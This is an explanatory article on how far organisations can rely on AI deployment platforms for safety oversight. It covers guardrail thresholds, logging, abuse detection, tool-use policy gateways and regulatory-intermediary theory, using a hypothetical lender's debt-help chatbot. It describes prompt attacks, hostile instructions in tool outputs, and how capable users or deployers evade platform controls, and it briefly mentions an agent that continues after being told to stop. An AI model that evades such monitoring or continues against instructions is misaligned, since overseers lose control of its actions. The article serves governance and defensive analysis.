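# Can safety oversight be outsourced to the platforms that deploy AI models?

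## What is a deployment platform, and what oversight does it sell?

A deployment platform sells organisations access to AI models they did not train, along with safety controls. A shop or bank that wants a chatbot, for example, usually sends text to a platform's model over the internet and pays for the answers, rather than building its own model. The platform usually also offers a record of each exchange and filters that block harmful text, and it enforces rules on what customers may do with the models. These controls resemble the work of a safety team, but whether a customer can use the platform as its safety team depends on which parts of that work the platform does, and for whose benefit.

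### From developer to user

The developer trains the model. The platform runs it, or passes requests on to whoever does, and sells access. The deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, and the user is the person who types the question. ShanShan Pa, writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, likens the developer to a car maker, the platform to a dealership or rental company, and the customer to the driver. The dealer must follow the maker's terms, pass them on to customers in language they understand, and provide content filters, usage monitoring and audit logs. The driver is responsible for how they drive. Pa's analogy treats the customer and the end user as the same person, but in many deployments they are different people. A member of the public who talks to the chatbot on a firm's website is more like a passenger in a car the firm chose.

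Real chains are longer. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, lists seven stages from chip makers to end users and places cloud companies upstream of developers, as suppliers of computing power. Amazon is both upstream and downstream of developers, because it supplies computing power and also sells finished models to deployers. OpenAI is both a developer and a platform. Because one company can have several roles, it is safer to think in terms of roles than companies.

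Brown (2023) argues in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that a working supply chain must give deployers information about how a model was developed, so that they can meet their own legal duties, and a way to report problems to the supplier who can fix them. Where a platform stands between developer and deployer, much of this communication has to pass through it.

### Four kinds of platform

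A model-hosting cloud rents out models from several developers. Amazon Bedrock, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Bedrock's main safety product is a guardrail, an automatic check that can block, alter or flag what goes into or comes out of a model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, customers can filter for hate speech, insults, sex, violence and criminal activity, and can describe in ordinary language the topics the model should avoid. AWS gives the example of a banking assistant that avoids investment advice. Customers can also remove personal data and compare each answer with a source document to catch invented facts. The same checks work on models that run outside Amazon, such as Google's Gemini.

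A developer can sell access to its models directly, through its own interface for programmers, as OpenAI does with its GPT models. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to grade requests by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly score high, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the customer's access to the model. Customers can attach a code to each request that represents one end user, so that OpenAI can block that person without blocking the rest of the organisation.

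An AI gateway is software that passes a deployer's requests to one or more models and applies access rules, filters and logging on the way. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells one. Cloudflare's *Guardrails* presents it as a way to apply a single safety policy across models from different providers. The gateway can also apply data-loss rules, which flag or block requests that contain material the deployer wants to keep internal. Another company may supply the filter. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes guardrails that run on Llama Guard, an openly available safety classifier from Meta. A deployer that calls an OpenAI model through such a gateway therefore depends on OpenAI, Cloudflare and Meta for a filtered answer.

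Agent platforms are the most involved in the deployer's business. An agent is software in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending an email to a sales lead. Salesforce's Agentforce supplies ready-made agents for common jobs, and *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns* describes its layers of control. Salesforce's policies bind every customer, and one of them forbids AI from making legal or important decisions unless a human makes the final decision. Each agent comes with standard topics and instructions, which the customer's administrator can rewrite. Software then flags toxic answers and stores interactions in event logs. In *How Agentforce Works*, Salesforce promotes the audit trail from these logs as a way to check that agents comply with the customer's policies.

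### Seven tasks, and a lender

A hypothetical consumer lender, which makes small personal loans, has a debt-help chatbot on its website. Borrowers who have missed a payment ask it what they owe, whether they can spread the debt over more months, and what will happen if they cannot pay. The lender runs the chatbot on Bedrock with the platform's filters switched on, so Bedrock's actual terms would apply. Oversight of the chatbot consists of seven tasks: setting rules, screening inputs and outputs, keeping logs, detecting misuse across accounts, having people review alerts, acting on breaches, and reporting incidents.

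AWS sets its own terms of use and passes on those of the model's developer. The lender has to write all the rules about debt, such as which repayment plans the chatbot may mention and when it must hand over to a person. Its security team can then apply one guardrail to every account in the company from a central point. This option became generally available with AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). AWS also requires customers who use its AI services for consequential decisions, which it says include access to credit and financial advice, to assess the risks and put suitable human oversight, testing and other safeguards in place. This requirement probably applies to a chatbot that tells a borrower which debt to pay first, but not to one that only reads out a balance.

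Amazon's software does the screening, at settings the lender chose. Microsoft's rival service, Foundry, has a different default. Its models come with a standard guardrail, and customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the content filters on the models that Microsoft itself sells there. Three measures describe how well such a check works. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. AWS advertises that its safeguards block up to 88% of harmful text and image content, which is a claim about maximum recall. It doesn't cover the false-positive rate, so the lender can't tell from it how many borrowers with ordinary questions the filter would turn away.

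The lender is responsible for keeping logs, which is easy to overlook. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that Bedrock does not log model inputs and outputs until the customer turns logging on and provides storage in its own account. Even then, the logs cover only calls through one of Bedrock's entry points, so if the lender's programmers use another, those calls are not recorded. Cloudflare's gateway, according to its *Logging* documentation, keeps logs unless the customer turns them off. A firm that moved from Cloudflare to Bedrock could therefore stop keeping records without anyone having decided to.

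The platform has to detect misuse across accounts, such as a dozen apparently unrelated customers sending the same fraud script, because the lender sees only its own account. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to run automated checks for breaches of its own terms or the developer's. For these checks, it stores all traffic for up to 30 days with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and only the traffic that a classifier flags with most OpenAI models, though some customers qualify for exemptions.

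AWS has published two different accounts of human review. One version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the process as fully automated, with no human review of users' inputs or models' outputs. Under the version that sets out rules for particular models, AWS staff may read flagged traffic to the two Claude Fable models. A lender that runs its chatbot on either of them cannot safely promise borrowers that nobody at Amazon will see their messages. Authorised Microsoft employees may also assess flagged content, unless Microsoft has approved the customer for a modified form of monitoring. All these reviewers are looking for abuse of the service. If the chatbot politely but wrongly tells a borrower that a late payment carries no charge, that is hardly abuse and is unlikely to raise an alert at Amazon, so somebody at the lender has to read transcripts to find the error.

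The platform and its customer divide the work of acting on breaches in much the same way. AWS may email the address on the account to ask how the customer is using Bedrock, and it may suspend access to one model or the whole service if the customer does not comply or reply. If the address belongs to a former employee, the customer might not learn of the problem until its chatbot stops working. The lender is responsible for correcting the borrower's account and rewriting the instructions that led to the wrong answer.

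The last task is reporting. If Bedrock detects apparent child sexual abuse imagery, AWS may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. AWS also handles incidents in Bedrock itself, according to its *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, while the customer shares responsibility for the security of its own use. If borrowers were misled by bad debt advice, the lender would have to be the one to tell them or a financial regulator, because it is the party that knows what the right advice was.

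### Buying, delegating and transferring

People use the word "outsourcing" for three different arrangements. A deployer buys a tool when it obtains software and decides how to use it. It delegates a task when the platform does the work and makes the judgements. It transfers responsibility only when the platform is also accountable if the work goes badly.

By that test, the lender has bought its screening and logging. Misuse detection is closer to delegation, except that a delegate normally follows the instructions of whoever appointed it, while the platform follows its own. AWS checks for breaches of its own terms and the developer's. OpenAI's blocks on individual users currently target suspicious biology and chemistry. Those risks are serious, but others are more likely to arise in a conversation about a missed loan payment.

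On paper, responsibility stays with the deployer. AWS tells its customers that they are responsible for what they and their users put into Bedrock and for the content they generate with it. A deployer can even take on more responsibility. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Some customers get approval to keep their content out of those logs, and they then become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. A lender that ran its chatbot on OpenAI's interface would have good reason to want its borrowers' troubles kept private this way, but it would then have to take back part of the monitoring it had hoped to hand over. How far a court or regulator would let such contracts determine who is responsible is a separate legal question.

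The platforms are fairly open about the work they leave to deployers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises deployers to attack their own product before others do and to have a person review outputs before use wherever possible, especially in high-stakes fields. It also recommends requiring users to register and having a person monitor the complaints channel. Salesforce asks customers to set rules for handing a conversation to a person, monitor their agents continuously, and regularly assess them for bias and robustness. This is a fair amount of skilled work, and a deployer with the staff to do all of it would need less help from a platform.

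### Why deployers want to hand the work over

Many companies that deploy AI models do not have the staff to oversee them. Brown warns that some companies that serve the public directly, perhaps small British businesses, will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in the systems they sell. Large firms have doubts too. MarTech's *Salesforce announces initiatives to bring trust and governance to AI agents* reports that in a Salesforce survey of more than 2,000 IT security leaders, 55% were not fully confident that they had the right guardrails to deploy agents. Salesforce published the figure while launching products to address that worry, so it is better evidence of demand for such products than of a gap in safety.

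The stronger argument for buying oversight from a platform is cost. A classifier for violent threats costs roughly the same to build whether one company uses it or ten thousand do. Platforms have customers on that scale. CIO Dive reported more than 12,000 Agentforce implementations by October 2025. A platform can also afford specialists who would have too little to do at any single lender.

The controls are also convenient because they come with the purchase, sometimes at no extra charge. OpenAI, for example, offers a free tool for detecting harmful content. On Foundry, the controls are on by default. A small firm that would never have commissioned a content filter still gets one, which probably makes it safer.

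The saving applies to work that customers have in common. A lender and a shoe shop can share a hate speech filter that neither could sensibly train alone. But the lender's policy on borrowers in hardship is specific to the lender. The platform can supply software that compares the chatbot's answers with that policy, but somebody still has to write the policy down correctly, notice when it changes, and judge whether the answers treat borrowers fairly. Having thousands of other customers doesn't let the platform do that work more cheaply than the lender can.

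## What makes a third party a dependable regulatory intermediary?

Rule-makers have long relied on regulatory intermediaries, third parties that help them apply their rules to those who must follow them. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has a limited number of inspectors for imported food, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who monitor the imports (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017, *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*). A platform that monitored its customers' use of AI models for safety would have a similar job, so research on auditors and certifiers is a useful guide to when such a platform would be dependable.

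### The RIT model

In their RIT model, Abbott and colleagues describe regulation as a relation between three parties. The regulator (R) makes a rule, the target (T) has to follow it, and the intermediary (I) works with the regulator to change what the target does. The regulator can be a private organisation. Fairtrade International, for example, sets standards for producers, and an independent company called FLOCERT audits the producers against them.

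A regulator usually brings in an intermediary because it lacks something the intermediary has, such as staff on the ground, access to the targets, specialist knowledge, independence, or legitimacy with the people concerned. An intermediary can help implement a rule by turning a broad requirement into working instructions and training people to follow them. It can monitor targets, and sometimes punish them by withdrawing a certificate. It can tell the regulator where a rule works badly. It can also build trust, because a regulator and a target may each believe a neutral party more readily than they believe each other. A platform already does several of these jobs. It implements a rule when it uses a guardrail to keep a banking assistant from giving investment advice, monitors when it detects abuse, and enforces when it suspends an account.

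A regulator may appoint an intermediary, or a target may hire one to meet the regulator's requirements, as companies hire external auditors. Sometimes there is no formal arrangement, and the regulator writes a rule expecting campaign groups to watch for breaches. Who chooses matters because intermediaries have goals of their own, as Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) stress in *Enriching the RIT Framework*. An auditing firm may work only for its fee. If the target pays that fee and can pick among several auditors, it can shop around for a lenient one. In 2012 a fire killed workers at a factory in Karachi that accredited private auditors had recently certified.

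The same paper extends the model to chains of intermediaries, in which an accreditation body checks the auditor who checks the producer, and somebody has to check the accreditation body. It also discusses capture, where an overseer serves its own interests or those of the parties it oversees instead of the purpose of the rules. A target can capture its auditor through the fee it pays. An intermediary can also come to lead the regulator, because it knows more about how the rules work in practice. Inspection firms, for instance, prefer checking documents to making visits, which costs more, and they press for rules that documents can satisfy. A platform would have a similar reason to favour rules that its filters can check.

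Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, studied credit rating agencies and argues that regulators find it much easier to give an intermediary power than to take it back. A regulator's dependence on an intermediary reflects how much it needs what the intermediary provides (essentiality) and how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere or do the work itself (substitutability). Dependence tends to grow because a regulator that has outsourced a task for years has little reason to keep up the skills to do it. Kruck expects power to be hardest to take back where the intermediary started out powerful, received a lot of authority and has held it for a long time.

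### Where a platform fits

Whether a platform fits the RIT model depends on whose rules it is applying. Suppose the lender runs its debt-help chatbot on one of Anthropic's models through Bedrock. For Anthropic's terms of use, the arrangement fits the RIT model, with Anthropic as a private regulator, AWS as the intermediary and the lender as the target. AWS has agreed to the role and has the means to carry it out.

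Under the rules that protect borrowers, by contrast, the regulator is a public body and the lender is still the target, but the public body has not asked AWS to do anything. AWS has sold the lender software. This arrangement is probably typical. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found provisions on evaluating AI in 17 of the jurisdictions it covered. In 11 of those 17, most of the provisions left the evaluation to the party being evaluated, such as a deployer testing the system it had adopted. A deployer that uses a platform's tools for such a test is getting help with a self-assessment, which is useful but does not give the regulator an independent view. Some laws do give platforms duties for particular harms, such as those that require cloud companies to report child sexual abuse material.

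The lender pays AWS and also chooses how strict the guardrail should be, much like a food producer that pays its auditor and can adjust the auditor's thermometer. This may be harmless if the lender wants to find its own mistakes, but it should worry a regulator that wants to rely on the result.

A platform may also be a target of regulation itself. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the problem for companies whose agent platforms can be used for any purpose a customer chooses. The legal duties depend on the use, which the platform can't predict when it designs the product. It can either exclude sensitive uses such as employment, credit or healthcare, by contract and by technical means, or build everything to the most demanding standard. If it excludes credit, which is the cheaper option, it has a legal reason to look for lenders among its customers. That would be real enforcement,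 but its purpose would be to keep the platform out of a stricter legal category, and any benefit to borrowers would be incidental.

Finally, the platform may have a stake in the developer whose models it sells, or may itself be the developer. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point to the financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They warn that when both companies benefit from rapid progress in AI, their incentive to collude on false reports is unusually strong.

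### What a compute provider can check

Heim and colleagues nevertheless think that cloud companies would make good intermediaries. Their proposal concerns compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power on which developers train and run advanced models. There are few providers large enough for this work, each typically serves several AI companies, and they already keep detailed records for billing. The paper gives them four roles:

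- As securers, they protect models and data from theft.
- As record keepers, they hold information about who used how much computing power, which investigators can consult after an incident.
- As verifiers, they check who a customer is and whether its activity matches what it has told the authorities.
- As enforcers, they limit or cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

Verifier is the hardest role, because providers promise not to read their customers' code and data. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can still establish two important facts about the workload a customer runs on its machines.

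A cloud provider may be able to tell whether a customer is training a model or using one to answer users' questions, because the two produce different patterns of activity. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with characteristic patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside internet. In research that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers trained on such technical readings reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten kinds of model. The conditions were easier than in a commercial data centre, since the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves on a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

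A cloud provider can also calculate an upper limit on the computing power a customer used, by multiplying the number of chips rented, their maximum speed and the length of the rental. If a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the customer cannot have performed more than about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The provider could therefore rule out a training run of 10²⁶ operations on those machines without looking at any data. But the customer could have split the run among several providers, who would have to share information to detect it.

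By contrast, a provider can't tell from such readings which data went into a model, which model a customer is running, or whether the customer carried out a particular safety test. To check, it would currently have to see the code or data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will help. This technique runs a job in a sealed part of the chip and lets the provider verify a chosen fact about the job without seeing the rest. When they wrote, it still needed development for this purpose.

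The proposal's case study was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and directed the Department of Commerce to make US compute providers identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Its replacement, Executive Order 14179, directed agencies to review their actions under the old order and imposed no reporting duty on compute providers. California has since passed a law on advanced models, SB 53, but its main duties fall on developers. The proposal therefore no longer has the federal scheme it was meant to build on.

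Heim and colleagues also exclude companies that sell access to ready-made models, the kind of service the lender buys, though they say the four roles could still help if a government wanted to regulate such services. A provider that rents out bare chips sees little more than activity on the machines, because the customer brings its own software. On Bedrock, the borrower's question and the model's answer pass through Amazon's systems, so how much AWS examines depends largely on policy and contract. But the two facts that a compute provider can verify most easily are of little use here, because a chatbot that misstates a late fee uses about as much computing power as one that gets it right.

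### From training a model to using it

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends the idea to 20 ways of overseeing a model while it answers requests, such as counting usage, identifying the account behind a request, filtering outputs and cutting off access. Ansari compared them with what AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell, and found that the basic technology for 15 of the 20 is already in commercial use.

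According to the study, a platform could use ten of these instruments as its main controls, compared with seven for a national regulator, five for countries acting under an international agreement and one for an industry regulating itself. A platform can use more of them because it already meters requests, runs filters and controls access. It can also add its own checks to the developer's. Google, for example, screens images sent to Anthropic's models on its cloud for suspected child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters.

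Ansari also rated how well each of the 20 mechanisms would work against somebody trying to defeat it. The table shows how many received an adequate rating against a hostile user and how many did against a hostile deployer.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability (state level) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The lender would be fairly well placed to stop an ordinary borrower from tricking its chatbot. A regulator worried about the lender itself could rely less on the platform's controls, because a capable deployer can avoid them by switching to a model on its own hardware. Output filtering, the control that platforms advertise most, was rated adequate only against low-capability users and deployers.

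These numbers are rough. Ansari alone rated the adversaries and the platform's powers, and a second person checked only a sample of the commercial readiness ratings. Ansari also confirmed the companies' features by searching their documentation for keywords, without reading all of it. Still, the difference between users and deployers is plausible, because a user of the lender's chatbot has to go through whatever controls the lender and platform have set up, while the lender can change some of them or leave the platform.

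### Five conditions

None of these works offers a test for deciding whether to depend on an AI platform, so this reference synthesizes its own five conditions from them: capability, information, independence, accountability and replaceability. The conditions apply to one task at a time because, as Abbott and colleagues point out, an intermediary may be very capable in one setting and not in another. Legitimacy is not on the list because it largely results from the other conditions. People have good reason to accept an overseer that is competent, independent and answerable.

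Capability means the platform can do the task well enough on the deployer's own traffic. Ansari's results are a reason not to assume this just because a product exists. It is a good sign if the platform publishes both the recall and the false-positive rate of its filter on similar material, or lets the deployer measure them. AWS's advertised figure of up to 88% falls short because it covers only recall.

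A competent overseer still needs information. The compute provider that Heim and colleagues describe can count operations accurately without knowing whether a safety test took place. To check this condition, the lender could take a conversation in which its chatbot gave a borrower the wrong balance and ask whether the platform could have found the error from the material it held. The platform passes if it had the correct balance to compare with the answer, and fails if someone at the lender would first have to look up the borrower's account, however good the platform's filter is.

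Independence means that neither the target nor the developer can improperly influence the result. It matters most when someone other than the deployer wants to rely on the oversight. It can be judged by what happens after an unwelcome finding. If a guardrail blocks more of the chatbot's answers than the lender would like, the lender can loosen it, but it can't loosen the checks AWS runs for breaches of its own terms. AWS is therefore more independent of the lender when it looks for abuse than when it screens answers on the lender's behalf. That doesn't make AWS independent of Anthropic, and a regulator would want evidence that AWS reports faults in Anthropic's models as readily as faults in anyone else's.

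Accountability requires that someone outside the platform can check its work and penalise it for failing. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want spot checks on compute providers, and perhaps licences. Published promises with dates attached are simple to check, because outsiders can compare them with what happened. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compared the notice that providers promise before changing a model with the notice they gave. Notice matters because a change can make earlier safety tests out of date. If a lender tested in March whether its chatbot treats different groups of borrowers fairly, and the provider changed the model in May, the March results would no longer cover the model in use. The study could check only two cases, and in both the providers had not kept to their own notice periods. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they are enough to make a written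 promise, by itself, weak evidence that a provider is dependable.

The replaceability criterion comes from Kruck's account of dependence. Whoever relies on the platform should be able to move the task elsewhere, or take it back, before a failure does serious damage. The best evidence of this is a rehearsal in which the lender runs its chatbot for a day with another company's filters and logs and gets comparable results. An untested plan is weaker evidence, since details such as whether logging is on by default can differ between platforms. Portable products such as Bedrock's guardrails, which also work on models outside Amazon, help only partly, because they make it easier for the lender to change models but may leave it more dependent on the guardrail.

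Being easy to replace can also make a platform less independent. A lender that can easily leave a platform for failing can also leave it for being strict, which is the shopping around that Abbott and colleagues warn about. For a deployer that wants to catch its own errors, the freedom to leave is almost entirely a benefit. A regulator that relied on the platform would need to be able to replace it too, and would want to know why the lender had switched.

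## How do filters, logs and policy rules work inside one deployment?

Suppose a borrower signs in to the lender's website and asks the debt-help chatbot, "I missed March's payment. Can I skip April too?" The lender has given the chatbot two tools, which are software the model can call, one to look up an account and the other to set up a repayment plan. Before the borrower gets an answer, the question can pass through an identity check, an input filter, the model, a rule on tool use and an output filter. It can also leave a log entry and set off an alert. The lender has to configure most of these steps, and what happens if it doesn't varies by platform.

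### The identity check

AWS checks the credentials of the lender's software before accepting a request. The borrower signs in with the lender, so AWS learns who the borrower is only if the lender passes that on. AWS's logs automatically record which of the lender's software roles made each call, and the lender can add tags, such as a case number. If the chatbot uses one role for everybody and the lender adds no tags, little besides the time and the text links a log entry to a particular borrower.

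Microsoft's data-protection service, Purview, also relies on the customer to include a login token, a signed digital record of who the user is, in the request. Without the token, Microsoft can't attach Purview's data security policies to that user's conversation.

### The input filter

The platform next runs the borrower's text through classifiers for particular kinds of harm. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists Bedrock's filters for hate speech, violence and other harms, as well as for prompt attacks, which are messages meant to make a model ignore its instructions or safeguards. Microsoft screens for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and prompt attacks by default. Neither company has a category for bad lending, and the borrower's question should pass every check.

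Each harm classifier returns a level, and the customer chooses the level at which the filter acts. Amazon and Microsoft use different scales, which are easy to confuse. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Amazon's levels measure confidence that the text is harmful, and a filter set to High blocks text even when that confidence is low. Microsoft's levels measure severity, and a filter set to High blocks only the most severe content, although Microsoft's documentation labels that setting "most restrictive". An administrator who moved the chatbot from Bedrock to Foundry and set every filter to High, to be careful, would get the weakest setting other than off.

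Google's Gemini API, through which programmers use its Gemini models, filters content by the probability that it is unsafe. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although the second could be more severe. Google Cloud's default method, described in *Safety and content filters*, uses both probability and severity, so customers can get different filters with Google's models depending on where they buy access.

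| Service | What the level measures | Strictest setting | If the customer sets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Confidence that the text is harmful | High | No guardrail runs |
| Microsoft Foundry | Severity of the content | Low | Medium, for questions and answers |
| Gemini API | Probability that the text is unsafe | Block most | Off, for Gemini 2.5 and later |

Google justifies its default by saying the models are safe. It always blocks some content, such as material that endangers children. Amazon's abuse detection may also run without a guardrail. On Google Cloud, a filter that is off returns no ratings, so the lender would have no data on what the filter might have caught.

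If a filter blocks a message, Bedrock replaces it with a notice that the lender can write. Microsoft and Google return an error, and the lender's programmers decide what the borrower sees.

The choice of threshold matters for a debt-help service because people in debt sometimes write in despair. Amazon lists no separate category for self-harm. Microsoft has one, but its examples of low severity include a person who describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. The default Medium threshold would let that message through. This is probably right, since an error message would be a cruel reply, but a lender that wants a trained person to take over the conversation has to arrange that separately. Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers on only eight languages, which don't include Polish, so a lender with Polish-speaking borrowers would have to run its own tests.

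### Blocking and detecting

Some services act on what they find, others only report it, and a standard Bedrock guardrail can do either. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three choices for customers: block the content, mask personal data with a tag such as "{NAME}", or take no action and return the finding. AWS suggests the third for testing. The lender can use it to see how many ordinary questions a strict filter would block before applying that filter to borrowers.

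In June 2026 Amazon released an API that lets programmers run safety checks of their choice at any step of an AI agent's work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) explains that an agent often takes dozens of steps to answer one request, and that each step carries different risks. The API returns a score between 0 and 1 for each safety check and never blocks or redacts anything, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*.

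The lender's code has to act on the scores. It might block a message that scores above 0.9, send one between 0.5 and 0.9 to a member of staff, and let the others through. If the programmers never write that code, even a message that scores 0.99 goes through. The new check covers harm categories, prompt attacks and personal data. It doesn't cover topics that the customer has banned or comparisons with source documents, so a lender that wants those also needs a standard guardrail.

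Foundry offers a similar choice for models, where a control can label content or block it. For agents, a control that finds something always blocks.

A regulator can't infer much from a lender's use of a detect-only product. Two lenders could both truthfully report that they run Amazon's check on every message, while one blocks at 0.3 and the other ignores the scores.

### The model and its tools

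The model receives the borrower's question along with the lender's instructions and any documents the lender's software has retrieved. This step has no threshold to set. The developer's training and the lender's instructions both influence the reply, and a lender that writes no instructions gets the model's general behaviour. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Bedrock's content filters don't screen that reasoning, so showing it to borrowers would be risky for the lender.

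In this case the model tries to call both tools, first to look up the account and then to set up a plan that moves April's payment to the end of the loan. A rule on tool use can block such a call before it runs. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes this method on AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. AWS advises customers to treat the model as untrusted, because nobody can predict or guarantee its decisions. It puts the rules, written in a language called Cedar, in a gateway between the agent and its tools. Once the customer attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks every tool call that no rule allows. A lender that attaches no rules doesn't get this protection, and the rules cover only the calls that go through the gateway.

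A rule can combine facts from two places. Suppose the lender allows the plan tool only if the borrower has hardship status and the plan adds no more than three months to the loan. The hardship status can come from the borrower's login token, which the model can't alter. The number of months comes from the model's request, and the gateway refuses the call if it is more than three. The same request always gets the same decision under the same rules, which makes such a rule much easier to test than a classifier.

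The lender must also choose one of the two modes in AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*. In one, the gateway enforces the rules. In the other, it only records whether it would have allowed each call. AWS provides the second mode for testing, but a lender that forgot to change it would log prohibited calls without stopping them. Since June 2026, customers can add content checks to these rules, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The checks cover what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns, which may contain hostile instructions.

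Microsoft's Foundry can check an agent at four points: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview, and the system covers only agents that customers build in Foundry's own agent service. A guardrail the customer assigns to an agent completely overrides the one on the underlying model. If the lender's security team set strict controls on the model and a programmer later gave the agent its own guardrail, only the programmer's settings would apply. In its guided set-up, Microsoft asks whether the agent can take consequential actions and recommends extra controls if the customer answers yes. The customer therefore has to know what the agent can do to get the right recommendation.

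### The output filter

Once the tools have responded, the model drafts an answer: "Yes, you can skip April, and we'll add the payment to the end of your loan." The draft is checked against the harm categories again. Bedrock also runs its personal-data filter and its grounding check, which compares the draft with source documents, if the lender has switched them on. The lender can also add a word filter, which catches exact words or phrases such as a competitor's name, and an automated reasoning check, which tests the draft against logical rules based on the lender's policy.

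The lender has to supply the documents for the grounding and reasoning checks. If its guide to repayment plans still shows last year's late fee, an answer that repeats the old fee will pass the grounding check.

Microsoft also has a grounding check, but it currently works only on models. If the lender adds it to a guardrail and assigns that guardrail to an agent, the check has no effect on the agent, as Microsoft explains in its documentation. Somebody who looked only at the guardrail's list of controls could easily believe that the chatbot's answers had been through the check.

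### Logs and alerts

If the lender has turned logging on, the Bedrock entry for this exchange contains the time, the model, the software role, the request and the answer. The entry is good evidence of what the model received and returned, but it can also be a privacy risk. AWS warns that content blocked by a guardrail still appears in these logs as plain text, so a filter that keeps an account number off the screen may leave it in the lender's storage.

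Other logs contain less. Microsoft's AI gateway logs record the model's name and the amount of text processed, while logging the messages is optional. *Azure OpenAI Integration*, from the log-analysis software company Elastic, notes that the default logs on Microsoft's OpenAI service omit inputs and outputs. With logs like these, the lender could prove that the chatbot answered a request at 14:02 but not what it told the borrower.

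The lender decides how long to keep its own logs and who may read them. It can't rely on the copies that OpenAI and AWS keep for abuse detection. AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS may hold a response for safety review even when the customer cannot retrieve it. If a borrower complains in August about an answer from May, the lender will need its own record. The retention setting applies to one AWS region at a time, so a lender that wants to forbid retention everywhere has to do so in each region.

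Data-sharing terms can change quickly. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers could use the model only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, to be kept for 30 days with human review. Under its current terms, AWS doesn't share this content with Anthropic. A lender that had described the June arrangement in its privacy notice would have had to rewrite the notice within months.

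When an agent works with several companies, the records of what it did are kept in several places. A Bedrock log covers one account in one region. If the chatbot asks an outside credit bureau for a report, the bureau keeps its own records under its own rules. OpenAI warns that something similar applies to data its customers send to outside tool servers. To reconstruct what happened, the lender needs each company to have kept its records and a way to link them, such as a case number attached to every call.

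Even complete records may not show why an agent did something. For example, the logs might show that the chatbot set up a three-month plan and that the gateway allowed it under the rule, but not whether the model chose the plan because it suited the borrower or because it misread the account.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in law. They argue that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or who is responsible for it. They have a reason to stress this gap, because they propose a legal registry of agents to fill it. The distinction still applies to the lender. A token with hardship status shows that the software had permission to set up a plan, but the lender's own files would have to show whether someone there had properly granted that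 status.

Someone also has to notice that there is something to investigate. When Bedrock blocks a message, the borrower gets a notice and the lender's software can get a technical trace, but the lender has to build any alert to staff. The platform's alerts are mostly about abuse, and the platform decides what triggers them.

Some problems become visible only over several messages, such as an agent that carries on after a user has told it to stop. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for such patterns without giving OpenAI's staff access to the conversations. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. When the customer is a lender, this helps protect borrowers' privacy, but the lender's staff have to investigate, because OpenAI's staff can't read the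 conversation unless the lender shares it.

### Facts that only the lender holds

Whether the chatbot's answer is safe depends on who receives it. If the first borrower has an approved hardship plan that allows a skipped payment, the answer is correct and probably a relief. A second borrower gets the same answer to the same question, but under that borrower's loan agreement a second missed payment counts as a default. The advice could lead to extra charges, a damaged credit record or a court claim, and it might put the lender in breach of its legal duties.

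The answer is the same in both cases. It is polite and falls into none of the harm categories, so a classifier that receives only the text has to give it the same score each time. The facts that distinguish the two borrowers are in the lender's account records and loan agreements. The platform can use those facts only if the lender supplies them in a form that the platform's checks can process.

### Rules that the customer writes

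Platforms reply that customers can write their own rules, but this is a fair reply only for some kinds of rule.

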